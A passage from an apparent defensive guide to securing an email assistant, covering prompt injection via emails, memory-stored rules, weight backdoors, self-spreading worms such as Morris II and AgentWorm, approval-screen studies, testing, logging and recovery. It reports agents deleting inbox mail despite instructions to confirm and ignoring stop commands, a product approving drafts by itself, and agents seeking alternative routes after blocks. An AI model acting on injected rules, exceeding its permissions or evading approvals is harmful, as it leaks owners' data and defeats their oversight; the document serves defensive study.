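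The newest models also resist most of these attacks without help. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect which attacks the benchmark includes, since other researchers have broken every leading model they tested with attacks that adapt. For a strong model, then, the main reason to use a design like CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

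This separation substantially reduces the number of tasks assistants complete, though the loss is smaller with better models. With Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, Multi-CaMeL lowered scores on industrial tasks by about 14 points. In Garby and colleagues' banking test, turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halved its score with both models they tried. That test has only 16 tasks, so each score could be off by 20 percentage points or more.

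With its memory component on, SEAgent used about a third more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on short jobs and took up to three times as long. On longer jobs with several agents, it used 32% to 39% fewer tokens because it loads only the relevant parts of the history. CaMeL's reader can be a smaller model than its planner, and Willison notes that it could run on the owner's own computer. The company hosting the planner would then see the owner's requests but none of the mail.

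Few owners can buy an assistant with these protections yet. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June. The agents mostly handled permissions by asking the user or having a second model review actions. A buyer can ask a vendor whether the model that chooses the tool calls ever reads the raw text of an email.

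### If the planner has a hidden trigger

Keeping emails away from the planner also helps against some backdoors in a model's weights. If the trigger is a phrase in the body of an email, it reaches only the reader, and a backdoored reader can do no more than return a false value.

However, the trigger may be a date or an ordinary word in the owner's request, in which case the planner can write a hostile plan before the assistant has opened any email. These designs aren't meant to prevent this. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy, and Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its authority only when outside material prompts it to.

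A hostile plan could name the attacker as the recipient. CaMeLoT labels anything written in the plan itself as trusted, so a rule that only requires a trusted recipient would allow the message. The strict confidentiality policy would still block the assistant from sending a tax return to someone who isn't among the document's permitted readers. It wouldn't prevent a deletion, because a deletion doesn't send anything.

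Garby and colleagues proved that a plan from a completely compromised model can do only what the tools' checks allow, provided that the plan endorses no untrusted data and the developer has labelled the sources correctly. Those checks must still be strict enough to stop a hostile plan, so the owner needs limits that don't depend on the planner, such as a list of approved recipients and no tool for permanent deletion.

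A stored rule can reach the planner if the harness loads the assistant's memory into the planner's context as if the owner had written it, so saved entries also need source labels. SEAgent stores these labels and restores them when it brings an old entry into a new request.

### Requests that fit poorly

A user who tells an assistant to "do what this email asks" lets whoever wrote the email choose the action. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack, but then it couldn't do the genuine task either. FIDES also blocks most banking requests to follow a file's instructions, and its developers consider this correct.

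When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a similar task, the planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The file's author could again control what the assistant did, even though the planner had never read the file.

Other requests fit poorly because the next step becomes clear only after the assistant has read something. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most failed tasks to plans made before the data was available. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required a change of plan. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require one and that also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page telling the user to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent. Progent, the rule-writing system from the previous section, also did much worse than the undefended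 agent, because it struggled to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools. These comparisons used GPT-4o, so the drop might be smaller with newer models.

A person who mostly asks for summaries, searches and messages to known contacts would probably notice little difference, but someone who wants an assistant to "deal with" the inbox would notice a lot.

FIDES offers a partial solution for that second person. The reader can choose from a short menu, such as "draft a reply", "propose a meeting time" and "file the message". A choice among *n* items carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 1.6 for three items, so the attacker can't use it to pass on their own instruction. But the email's author can still influence which item the reader picks, so the menu should contain only actions the owner would let any stranger set off. Drafting a reply qualifies, but paying an invoice doesn't.

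## Choosing which actions a person must approve

The owner may sometimes want the assistant to pay an invoice or send a document to a new contact, but a stranger's email should not be able to trigger these actions. The permission layer can hold them until the owner approves. This helps only if the owner reads the request and understands what will happen. People who see many requests tend to stop reading them, so the assistant should ask rarely and include enough detail for the owner to judge each action.

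### Sorting actions into three tiers

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows safe ones, and asks a person about the rest. The software sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. For a mailbox, the damage depends mostly on who else the action affects and whether information leaves the mailbox.

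In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes of reversibility. An action counts as exactly reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the person undoing it needs nobody else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Moving a message to the trash meets all three conditions. Sending a message does not meet the third, even if the sender can delete it afterwards.

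Cancelling a meeting is a less clear case. The owner can restore the calendar entry, but the guests have already received the cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi's rules depend mainly on whether the entry can be restored. An owner should probably be stricter and require approval whenever another person will notice. Sorting actions also takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 and were higher for 67.

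Whether a call can leak data depends on what the assistant has already read. Once the assistant has read any data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software puts every call that could carry data out into the highest class, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. They replayed recorded benchmark runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. Their rule would have required approval for all 29 of those actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval for every change would have covered 18. Both rules led to about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run, so an assistant doing ten similar tasks a day would make about 16 requests, which is already a lot for one person.

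For the example assistant, a reasonable sorting is:

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Who else is affected? | Does information leave? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, read and summarise mail | Nothing to undo | Nobody | No | Free |
| Add labels, write drafts | Yes | Nobody | No | Free |
| Move mail to the trash | Yes, until the trash is emptied | Nobody | No | Free for a few messages, then ask |
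| Edit the owner's own calendar entries | Yes | Nobody | No | Free |
| Accept or cancel a meeting | Only partly | The other guests | A little | Ask |
| Send a standard confirmation to an approved contact | No | The recipient | A little | Free, with an hourly limit |
| Send any other message | No | The recipient | Yes | Ask |
| Delete mail permanently, add a forwarding rule, run commands, change these rules | Often not | Possibly many people | Possibly | Never |

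The surest way to enforce "never" is to not give the assistant the tool. An action that nobody has assigned to a category should count as "ask". An assistant that can only write drafts needs hardly any approval requests, because the owner approves each message by sending it.

The permission layer has to enforce approval because a model can ignore instructions to ask first. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that some approval steps exist only as instructions to the model. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

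### What the request must show

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to tell Anna that Tuesday works. Anna's email contains a trigger, so the assistant attaches the owner's tax return and copies in a stranger. If the assistant then asks "Send the reply?", the owner will say yes because they just asked for a reply.

The permission layer has the actual tool call, so it can show this instead:

| | What will happen | Where the value came from |
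|---|---|---|
| To | Anna's address | The owner's contacts |
| Copy to | An address the owner has never used | An email that arrived today |
| Message | "Tuesday suits me." | The assistant |
| Attachment | Tax return | The owner's files |
| The owner's request | "Tell Anna Tuesday suits me" | Typed by the owner |
| Undo | Not possible after sending | The permission layer's rules |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details help. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four versions of the approval screen and judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

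| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

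The exact details of a request weren't always enough for a reviewer to judge it, because some requests looked harmless without their history. In one case, the user had said that an auditor could have summary totals only. The agent asked to send the auditor a file that it had built from the raw invoices. The recipient was right and the file name was ordinary, so a reviewer needed to know both the instruction and where the file's contents came from.

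The improvement from the third screen to the fourth could be chance, since each group had only 20 people. The fourth screen didn't help when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, and both groups approved 7 of 30 such requests.

The model shouldn't write the approval request, because its description can leave out a recipient. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used 15 language models as approvers. The approvers caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action and 98% when separate software built the description from the tool call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test. No people took part, so the gain for human approvers may be smaller.

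An approval should also cover only the action shown on the screen. European payment rules require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the approval code stop working if either changes. Many agents lack this protection. In four of the eight agent runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues could check, the action could still change after approval. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), makes each approval valid for one execution and cancels it if the target or a value changes.

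### How current products ask

Michael and Roesner checked what the permission settings of their five commercial agents really did.

| Product | How it asked | What the user couldn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an email draft by itself |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders and for permission to delete | The user couldn't withdraw a permission within the app, and old sessions kept theirs |
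| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked about every action that had a permission setting | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automatic reviewer | The reviewer covered every tool in the session or none |

The Claude chatbot's unrequested approval did little harm, because the user had asked for a draft, and a draft stays in the mailbox. But someone who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

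These settings change quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace individual approvals by default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A buyer should test each setting with a harmless message and check the log to see whether the product waits for approval.

### How often people catch a bad request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that people are careless.

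Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the test replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results while arguing for its automated check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm, and a command is harder to read than an email address. But Hossain and colleagues' better results may be too optimistic for daily use, because their volunteers made only 12 decisions each and half of the requests were unsafe. The owner of an email assistant will see hundreds of harmless requests for each bad one, as Anthropic's testers did on a smaller scale.

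Yan's study is closer to everyday use. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first set their own rules, and approved 67% of the excessive actions that those rules referred back to them.

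Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a user might welcome an extra call to the airport. Others are harder to defend. For example, in the group that set rules, 17 of the 29 people asked let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Warnings help few people notice a compromised assistant. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with a compromised assistant, and 8.6% noticed a problem. The rate was 2.7% with a fixed disclaimer and 17.2% with an alert that interrupted the task. In the email task, the rate with the interrupting alert was only 15%, apparently because checking an email takes effort. Some people who saw a warning but missed the attack trusted the assistant more afterwards.

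Fatigue also leads people to switch approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 requests that didn't explain what would happen. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

### Are approvals the last reliable barrier?

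Approval requests come just before the action, so the owner can stop it whether the rule behind it was in the model, its memory or an email. The owner also knows things that no software does, such as whether the accountant asked for last year's tax return. Despite their results, Li and colleagues call the user the implicit last line of defence because no technical safeguard is fully reliable.

The argument against requiring a person's approval is that people approve nearly everything, and software may do better. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in its test. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

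Repeated attempts help an attacker get past human approval, as they do with filters. With the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused about 76% of unsafe requests. If each decision is independent, an attacker who makes five such requests has about a 75% chance of getting at least one approved. The permission layer should therefore merge duplicate requests, limit how many can be pending, and stop prompting after repeated refusals.

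The evidence against relying on approvals is stronger. Approvals may be the last barrier, but they are unreliable, so an owner shouldn't give the assistant a dangerous power just because it will ask before using it. Approvals are still worth having for a few actions whose details the owner can check in seconds.

An automated check can screen requests before the owner sees them, but it has limits too. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This makes the check harder to mislead, but it often can't determine where a value came from. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, usually because it treated something the user had said as broader permission than the user had given.

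### When nobody is there to ask

If no one answers an approval request during an unattended mail check, the permission layer should treat it as refused. The assistant can save a draft, put the request in a queue and carry on with the other messages. If the owner approves the request later, the layer should check that nothing relevant has changed, such as whether the meeting slot is still free.

When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it follows a stricter rule and ends the run after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. An email assistant could use a similar limit, because agents often look for another way to do something after it is blocked. However, if the assistant gets confused and reaches the limit, the rest of the mail may go unread until morning.

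### Blanket approvals

"Always allow" is the option that saves users the most effort, but it also gives them the least control. Anthropic found that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program.

Having the assistant ask every time isn't a safe compromise either. In Yan's study, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked every excessive action without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

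A narrow rule is usually better than both. According to Yan, the ConLeash system in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. For example, the assistant's owner might let it send Anna meeting confirmations without attachments until the end of the month. A rule that allowed any message to Anna would also let the assistant send her the tax return.

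### When the owner asked but the details are wrong

Approval requests are hardest to judge when the owner is expecting them. For example, a corrupted memory entry might supply the wrong email address for the owner's accountant. Everything else on the screen would match what the owner asked for, and few people know their accountant's address by heart.

The approval screen should therefore highlight any important value, such as an address, that came from neither the owner's request nor the owner's contacts, so that the owner can check it against a source other than the email that supplied it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some frameworks that let the user edit a request before approving it. With this feature, the owner can correct an address without starting again.

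*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people read plans more carefully, although many of the rejected plans may simply be bad. For a long task, the owner could approve the plan first and then approve only the exact details of anything the assistant sends.

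### Delays, batches and undo

Delayed sending lets an action go ahead unless the owner cancels it in time. If the owner looks at the assistant at regular intervals of *g*, and the delay is *d*, then

$$
\Pr(\text{owner stops a bad action})=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{g}\right)\times r
$$

where *r* is the chance that the owner recognises the problem, about 0.76 with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. With that *r* and a ten-minute delay, an owner who looks every two hours would stop about 6% of bad messages. With immediate confirmation, nothing leaves until the owner answers, so the same owner would stop 76%. A delay is a convenience for low-risk messages while the owner is at the screen, and does almost nothing overnight. Yan suggests short countdowns only for reversible actions.

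Batching approval requests reduces interruptions, but an owner who approves ten at once may overlook the bad one. A batch should contain only similar, low-risk requests, such as meeting confirmations to known contacts, with anything unusual shown separately.

Undo is the best option where it works, because the assistant doesn't have to ask for approval, but it requires preparation. In *CoAgent* (2026), before making a change, every tool saves what it will need to reverse it. External emails and payments can't be reversed, so the system holds them until earlier work is final. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

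Restoring an old copy can also destroy newer work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file after someone else had edited it, they lost the later edits. Software should check for later changes before it restores anything.

*NaSh* (2025) notes that some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If the trash empties after 30 days, an owner who is away for five weeks could lose messages that the assistant threw out on the first day. The owner could stop the assistant from moving mail to the trash during the trip, or have someone else check the trash.

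## Testing the assistant, watching it and recovering

Recipient lists, approval screens and other limits protect the owner only if the software enforces them as configured, and it doesn't always. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, found 14 public reports of faults in OpenClaw's approval system. One user reported that a security setting had no effect in a particular version. Another found that permanently approving one harmless command approved far more than that command. (These researchers are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built WhisperBench.)

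### Test the permission layer first

The first test should bypass the model, using a small script to send tool calls straight to the permission layer as if the model had requested them. If a tester instead asks the assistant to email a stranger and the model declines, the tester doesn't learn whether the permission layer would have blocked the message. Matsuoka separates four outcomes that are easy to confuse in a test report: the model recognised the attack, the model refused, the permission layer denied the call, or the system recovered without loss. Only the last two are reliable if the model is compromised.

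Suppose the example assistant can write drafts, send standard confirmations to approved contacts, and ask the owner about other messages. The test might include these calls:

| Tool call | Required result |
|---|---|
| Send a standard confirmation to an address that isn't on the approved list | Refused |
| Send one to an approved contact, with a stranger copied in | Refused |
| Change the recipient after the owner has approved a message | The approval no longer counts |
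| Search for mail from three years ago | Refused, or no results |
| Add an outside guest to a calendar entry | Refused |
| Create a forwarding rule, or run a command | No such tool |
| Edit the approved list or the standing instructions | Refused |
| Write to memory during an unattended run | Refused |
| Save a draft, or send a standard confirmation to an approved contact | Allowed |

The last row is there because a broken permission layer that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. The tester should also check the Sent folder and the receiving mailbox, since an error message doesn't prove that nothing was sent.

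Matsuoka wants every route to an action to pass through the same check, including alternative tool names, background jobs, retries and settings changes, so each route needs its own test. Ordinary software usually returns the same result for the same call, so one trial per call is normally enough. The owner can rerun the test script in minutes after an update. If a forbidden call gets through, it makes sense to fix that before testing anything else.

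### Test the whole assistant with dummy data

The second test covers the model and its harness together. Like the earlier test for hidden triggers, it uses invented messages and the exact setup the owner will run. It needs a separate mail account with its own credentials, and another account for the outsider's role. It should not connect to any of the owner's real mail, contacts or files.

1. In the first session, the assistant reads a mailbox that contains some hostile test messages, and the tester asks for something ordinary, such as a summary.
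2. The tester reads everything the assistant saved, then restarts it.
3. In the second session, the tester makes more ordinary requests. Models in Li and colleagues' Sleeper Attack benchmark often resisted an attack at first and failed in a later session, so a test that stops after one session would miss these failures.
4. The tester runs the scheduled mail check with nobody available to answer approval requests.
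5. The tester restores the account, the memory and the settings to their original state before the next trial. Otherwise, a note left over from one trial could affect the next.

A longer test would also cover what happens after the harness summarises old conversations or the owner restores a backup.

The tester should judge each trial by the logged tool calls and the state of the mailbox, because the assistant's reply may look normal. In a Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model (Dziemian, 2026).

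**Using AgentDojo.** Few owners can write a good set of attacks, so a published benchmark is a sensible place to start. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated workplaces with dummy data. The one closest to the example assistant has an inbox, a calendar and a file store. Each test pairs a normal request with an attacker's goal. Software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether, for instance, a message was sent. The benchmark doesn't use a language model to judge the result, because an attack might mislead that model too.

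The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, of which 240 were in the email and calendar environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. AgentDojo reports three scores:

- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it
- the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the task, with no harmful side effects
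- the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved

An owner needs all three, because an assistant that never does anything has a perfect attack score.

AgentDojo supplies its own simulated tools, so a standard run tests the model and any defences the tester has connected to it, but not the permissions on the owner's Gmail account. A developer can test a custom agent with the benchmark, while someone buying a finished product will probably have to ask the vendor for results.

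The buyer should ask for results on each kind of harm, not only an average. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes tests of a Claude model from October 2024, in which attacks had an average success rate of 57% across five goals. The average rose to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files, and their success rates varied widely. Even a low success rate for stealing and deleting files would matter more than a high one for sending a harmless email.

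The benchmark's standard attacks are also relatively easy to resist. The strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time against that Claude model, but new attacks written specifically for it succeeded 81% of the time. An assistant that passes the benchmark may therefore still fail against an attacker who has studied it. The newest models resist almost all the standard attacks, so an assistant that fails them isn't ready to use.

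### What a clean result means

Suppose an assistant gets through 300 independent trials without a harmful action. If its true failure rate per hostile message is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$
(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%
$$

The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a tester needs 299 clean trials to reach this standard for a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

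A failure rate of 1% is not very reassuring for a mailbox that anyone can write to. If 20 hostile messages arrive, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$
1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%
$$

One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. The tester should find and fix the cause, then test again with new messages, because rerunning the old ones would mostly show that the fix works on the message that prompted it.

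**Counting the trials.** The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and test messages often aren't. Ten messages written from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction:

$$
n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}
$$

Here *m* is the number of messages per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 30 templates, ten messages from each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 messages give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation. AgentDojo's 240 email cases aren't fully independent either, because they share only six attacker goals. If an expert sends a hundred messages and adjusts each one based on the result of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial.

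A clean result is also weak evidence of good protection if an unprotected assistant would have passed the same test. To check, the tester can run the same messages against a copy of the assistant with its protections switched off, still using dummy data. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds against 90% of badly protected assistants and 10% of well-protected ones. One clean result then cuts the odds that an assistant is badly protected to a ninth of what they were. If the success rates are instead 90% and 85%, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third.

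**Attacks outside the test.** The 1% bound applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate for other inputs, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. For example, a clean result on three hundred emails with hidden instructions is very little evidence that the assistant will resist false claims of authorisation.

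Hidden triggers are the extreme case. If a trigger is an unknown pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of ordered pairs is

$$
50{,}000^2=2.5\text{ billion}
$$

If a trigger can be any two words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs, and a million trials that each test one pair cover 0.04% of them. A tester could cover far more by putting many pairs into each message, but adding a third word to the trigger would multiply the number of combinations by 50,000. Backdoor scanners can narrow the search for some backdoors in the model's weights. For the rest, the owner has to rely on permissions that limit the damage and on noticing when something goes wrong.

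### Watching the assistant in use

The permission layer should log every tool call where the assistant can't edit or delete entries. Matsuoka's list of what to record includes the model version, the prompt, the requested action, the permission layer's decision, the network destination and the result. For an email assistant, every change to its memory is also worth logging, along with the source of the new text. The Sent folder can't replace this log, because an assistant that can move mail to the trash may be able to remove the record of what it sent.

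*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends linking log entries so that tampering is visible. Each entry gets a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous fingerprint:

$$
h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,\text{entry}_i)
$$

Here *H* is the function that produces the fingerprint, and ∥ joins the two pieces of text. Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate them all, so the latest fingerprint should also go to a separate account now and then. For one person's assistant, just keeping the log on another computer or in another account is probably enough.

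The log will contain a lot of private mail, so it needs as much protection as the mailbox. It should also go back several months, because a stored rule may have arrived long before it activated.

A honeytoken is a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is a warning. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to Spitzner, who described fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. A mailbox owner could add an invented password for an account that exists only to report login attempts, or a document containing a unique web address that sends an alert when anyone opens it. The online service Canarytokens produces such documents and addresses.

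*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps real credentials in the software that runs the tools and puts dummy ones in the text the model reads. The model then has no real password to leak, and a dummy in its output suggests that something is wrong. But the prototype doesn't check the contents of tool calls, which an email assistant would use to send a secret. The permission layer should search outgoing messages, web addresses and calendar invitations for the dummies, although a simple text search will miss a dummy that the model has rewritten.

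Dummies catch bulk theft better than the theft of one chosen document. If *d* of the *N* documents within reach are dummies and an attacker takes *k* of them at random, then

$$
\Pr(\text{at least one dummy taken})=1-\binom{N-d}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}
$$

If five of 100 documents are dummies, an attacker who picks documents at random has a 5% chance of taking a dummy when taking one document and about a 42% chance when taking ten. An attacker who wants only the tax return will probably never touch a dummy unless it looks like a tax return.

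**Alerts.** A few events are rare enough in normal use to justify an immediate alert:

- the assistant tries to contact someone for the first time
- it reads a stranger's email, opens an unrelated private file and then tries to send something
- an unattended run tries to change memory, settings or mail filters
- the permission layer refuses several calls in a row

A refused tool call may be the only visible sign that a dormant rule has activated, so the owner should find out what caused it. These calls are easy to ignore because the harm didn't happen.

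Alerts should go to a phone or to an account the assistant can't access. If they arrive in the mailbox the assistant manages, it could file them away before the owner sees them. The owner can test the alerts in the dummy account by contacting a new address and using one of the fake passwords. If harmless events set off alerts every day, the rules need narrowing.

### Rules that spread through outgoing mail

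A compromised assistant that sends mail can also put other people's assistants at risk. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, showed this in a laboratory with email assistants they had built and a public collection of real business emails. Their worm, Morris II, leaked private data in the emails that compromised assistants wrote. About one in five of these emails compromised a new assistant. The researchers didn't test the worm on any real product, and Matsuoka found no evidence of an uncontrolled outbreak in public email.

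Whether such a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new assistants each compromised one reaches before somebody cleans it:

$$
\text{new cases per assistant}=\text{emails written}\times\text{share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant}\times 0.2
$$

The outbreak dies out if each infected assistant causes fewer than one new case on average. At the laboratory rate of 0.2, an assistant that sends 50 emails before its owner notices causes an average of half a new case if 5% of the recipients are vulnerable, and three if 30% are. That rate may not apply to other assistants, but the formula shows why quick detection and limits on automatic sending also protect the people the owner writes to.

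Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compares what goes into the model with what comes out. It caught every worm they tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. An assistant that writes 20 messages a day would cause about one false alarm every three days.

AgentWorm tested an unmodified copy of OpenClaw on an isolated network. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five models and counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the attacker's rule, carried out its payload after a restart, and passed the rule to another agent. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall, ranging from 40% with the most resistant model to 84% with the least resistant. Among the delivery routes, add-ons had the highest success rate, at 82%. In a smaller test on Hermes, an adapted version of the attack succeeded 57% of the time.

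They tried several protections with four of the models, including the written warning and the temporary sandbox mentioned earlier:

| Protection | Rule saved | Payload ran | Rule passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| General written caution | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 55% |
| The most specific written warning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 37% |
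| Restrictions on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Isolated temporary workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions look perfect in the last column only because they stopped the payload. Most agents still saved the rule and passed it on.

The temporary workspace stopped the full chain in every trial. This result is more convincing than zero successes in a few hundred trials would normally be, because it depends on how the workspace works and not on the model's judgement. But a temporary workspace only prevents a rule from surviving in those files. An assistant with a mail credential can still send the wrong message before the session ends.

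Restarting an agent without such a workspace didn't help. In 90 further trials, the saved rule was still there after five restarts every time.

### What to do after a suspected activation

Researchers have studied recovery much less than prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, catalogued 452 safeguards and found only two for recovery. The procedure below is therefore based more on ordinary security practice than on experiments with assistants. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) advises deciding on the procedure when the owner starts using the assistant, because it is hard to devise one just after finding a leak.

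1. **Stop the assistant.** Shut down the harness and its scheduler, cancel queued jobs, and switch off synchronisation with other devices. Telling the model to stop isn't reliable.
2. **Revoke its credentials** on the mail provider's website and at every other service it could use. Deleting a credential from the harness doesn't disable a stolen copy. Remove any unfamiliar forwarding rules as well, after taking a screenshot, because they keep working when the assistant is off.
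3. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the logs, memory, settings, add-ons and suspicious email to a place the assistant can't access, and record the exact model version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating suspect entries and tracing where they came from before deleting anything.
4. **Find where the rule sat.**
5. **Remove it**, by replacing the model, rebuilding memory and settings, or removing the add-on.
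6. **Deal with the consequences.** Change any password the assistant could read, and warn people who received messages from it.
7. **Return access gradually.**

Steps one and two come first because they work even when nobody knows what the trigger was or where the rule is. An owner can practise and time them in the test account.

**Finding the rule.** The log may show which memory entry or add-on supplied the recipient's address. If it doesn't, someone with the technical skill can replay the incident in an isolated copy of the assistant with dummy credentials and no outbound channel, changing one thing at a time.

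| Change in the replay | What to suspect if the harmful action stops |
|---|---|
| Leave out the suspicious email | The email supplied the instruction or the trigger |
| Start with empty memory and original settings | A stored rule |
| Disable the add-ons | An add-on |
| Use a known-good model | A weight backdoor, or an injected instruction that the new model happens to ignore |

The replay should keep the original date and tools, in case the trigger depends on them. Each version needs several runs because a model's output varies. If the harmful action normally happens in 60% of runs, there is only about a 1% chance that five runs would all miss it. If it normally happens in 20% of runs, that chance rises to about a third, and five runs would be too few.

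**Why the wrong repair fails.** Suppose the assistant sent the owner's tax return to a stranger after the accountant wrote. The owner suspects the model and replaces it. But the rule was in a memory entry that the assistant had saved from a stranger's email a month earlier. The harness loads the same entry into the new model's context, and the next message from the accountant activates it again. Other incomplete repairs fail in similar ways:

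| Repair | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|
| Deleting the email | A rule in memory, settings, an add-on or the model |
| Replacing the model | Everything stored outside the model |
| Clearing memory | Altered settings, a backdoored model, or an add-on that writes the entry again |
| Removing an add-on | Anything the add-on has already written to memory or settings |
| Restoring last week's backup | A rule that arrived before last week |

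The assistant may also have copied the rule in a hostile entry when it summarised the entry, indexed it for later searches or used it in a new skill. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends tracing everything derived from the original entry, and recording which stores somebody checked and which they couldn't. Tracing is much easier if the harness has recorded the origin of each entry from the start.

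When the owner can't find the rule, rebuilding everything is safest. Matsuoka recommends reconstructing memory from records of known origin, reinstalling add-ons from fixed versions, and checking start-up settings one by one. Rebuilding erases some useful memory, but it is usually worth it when the assistant had access to the whole mailbox.

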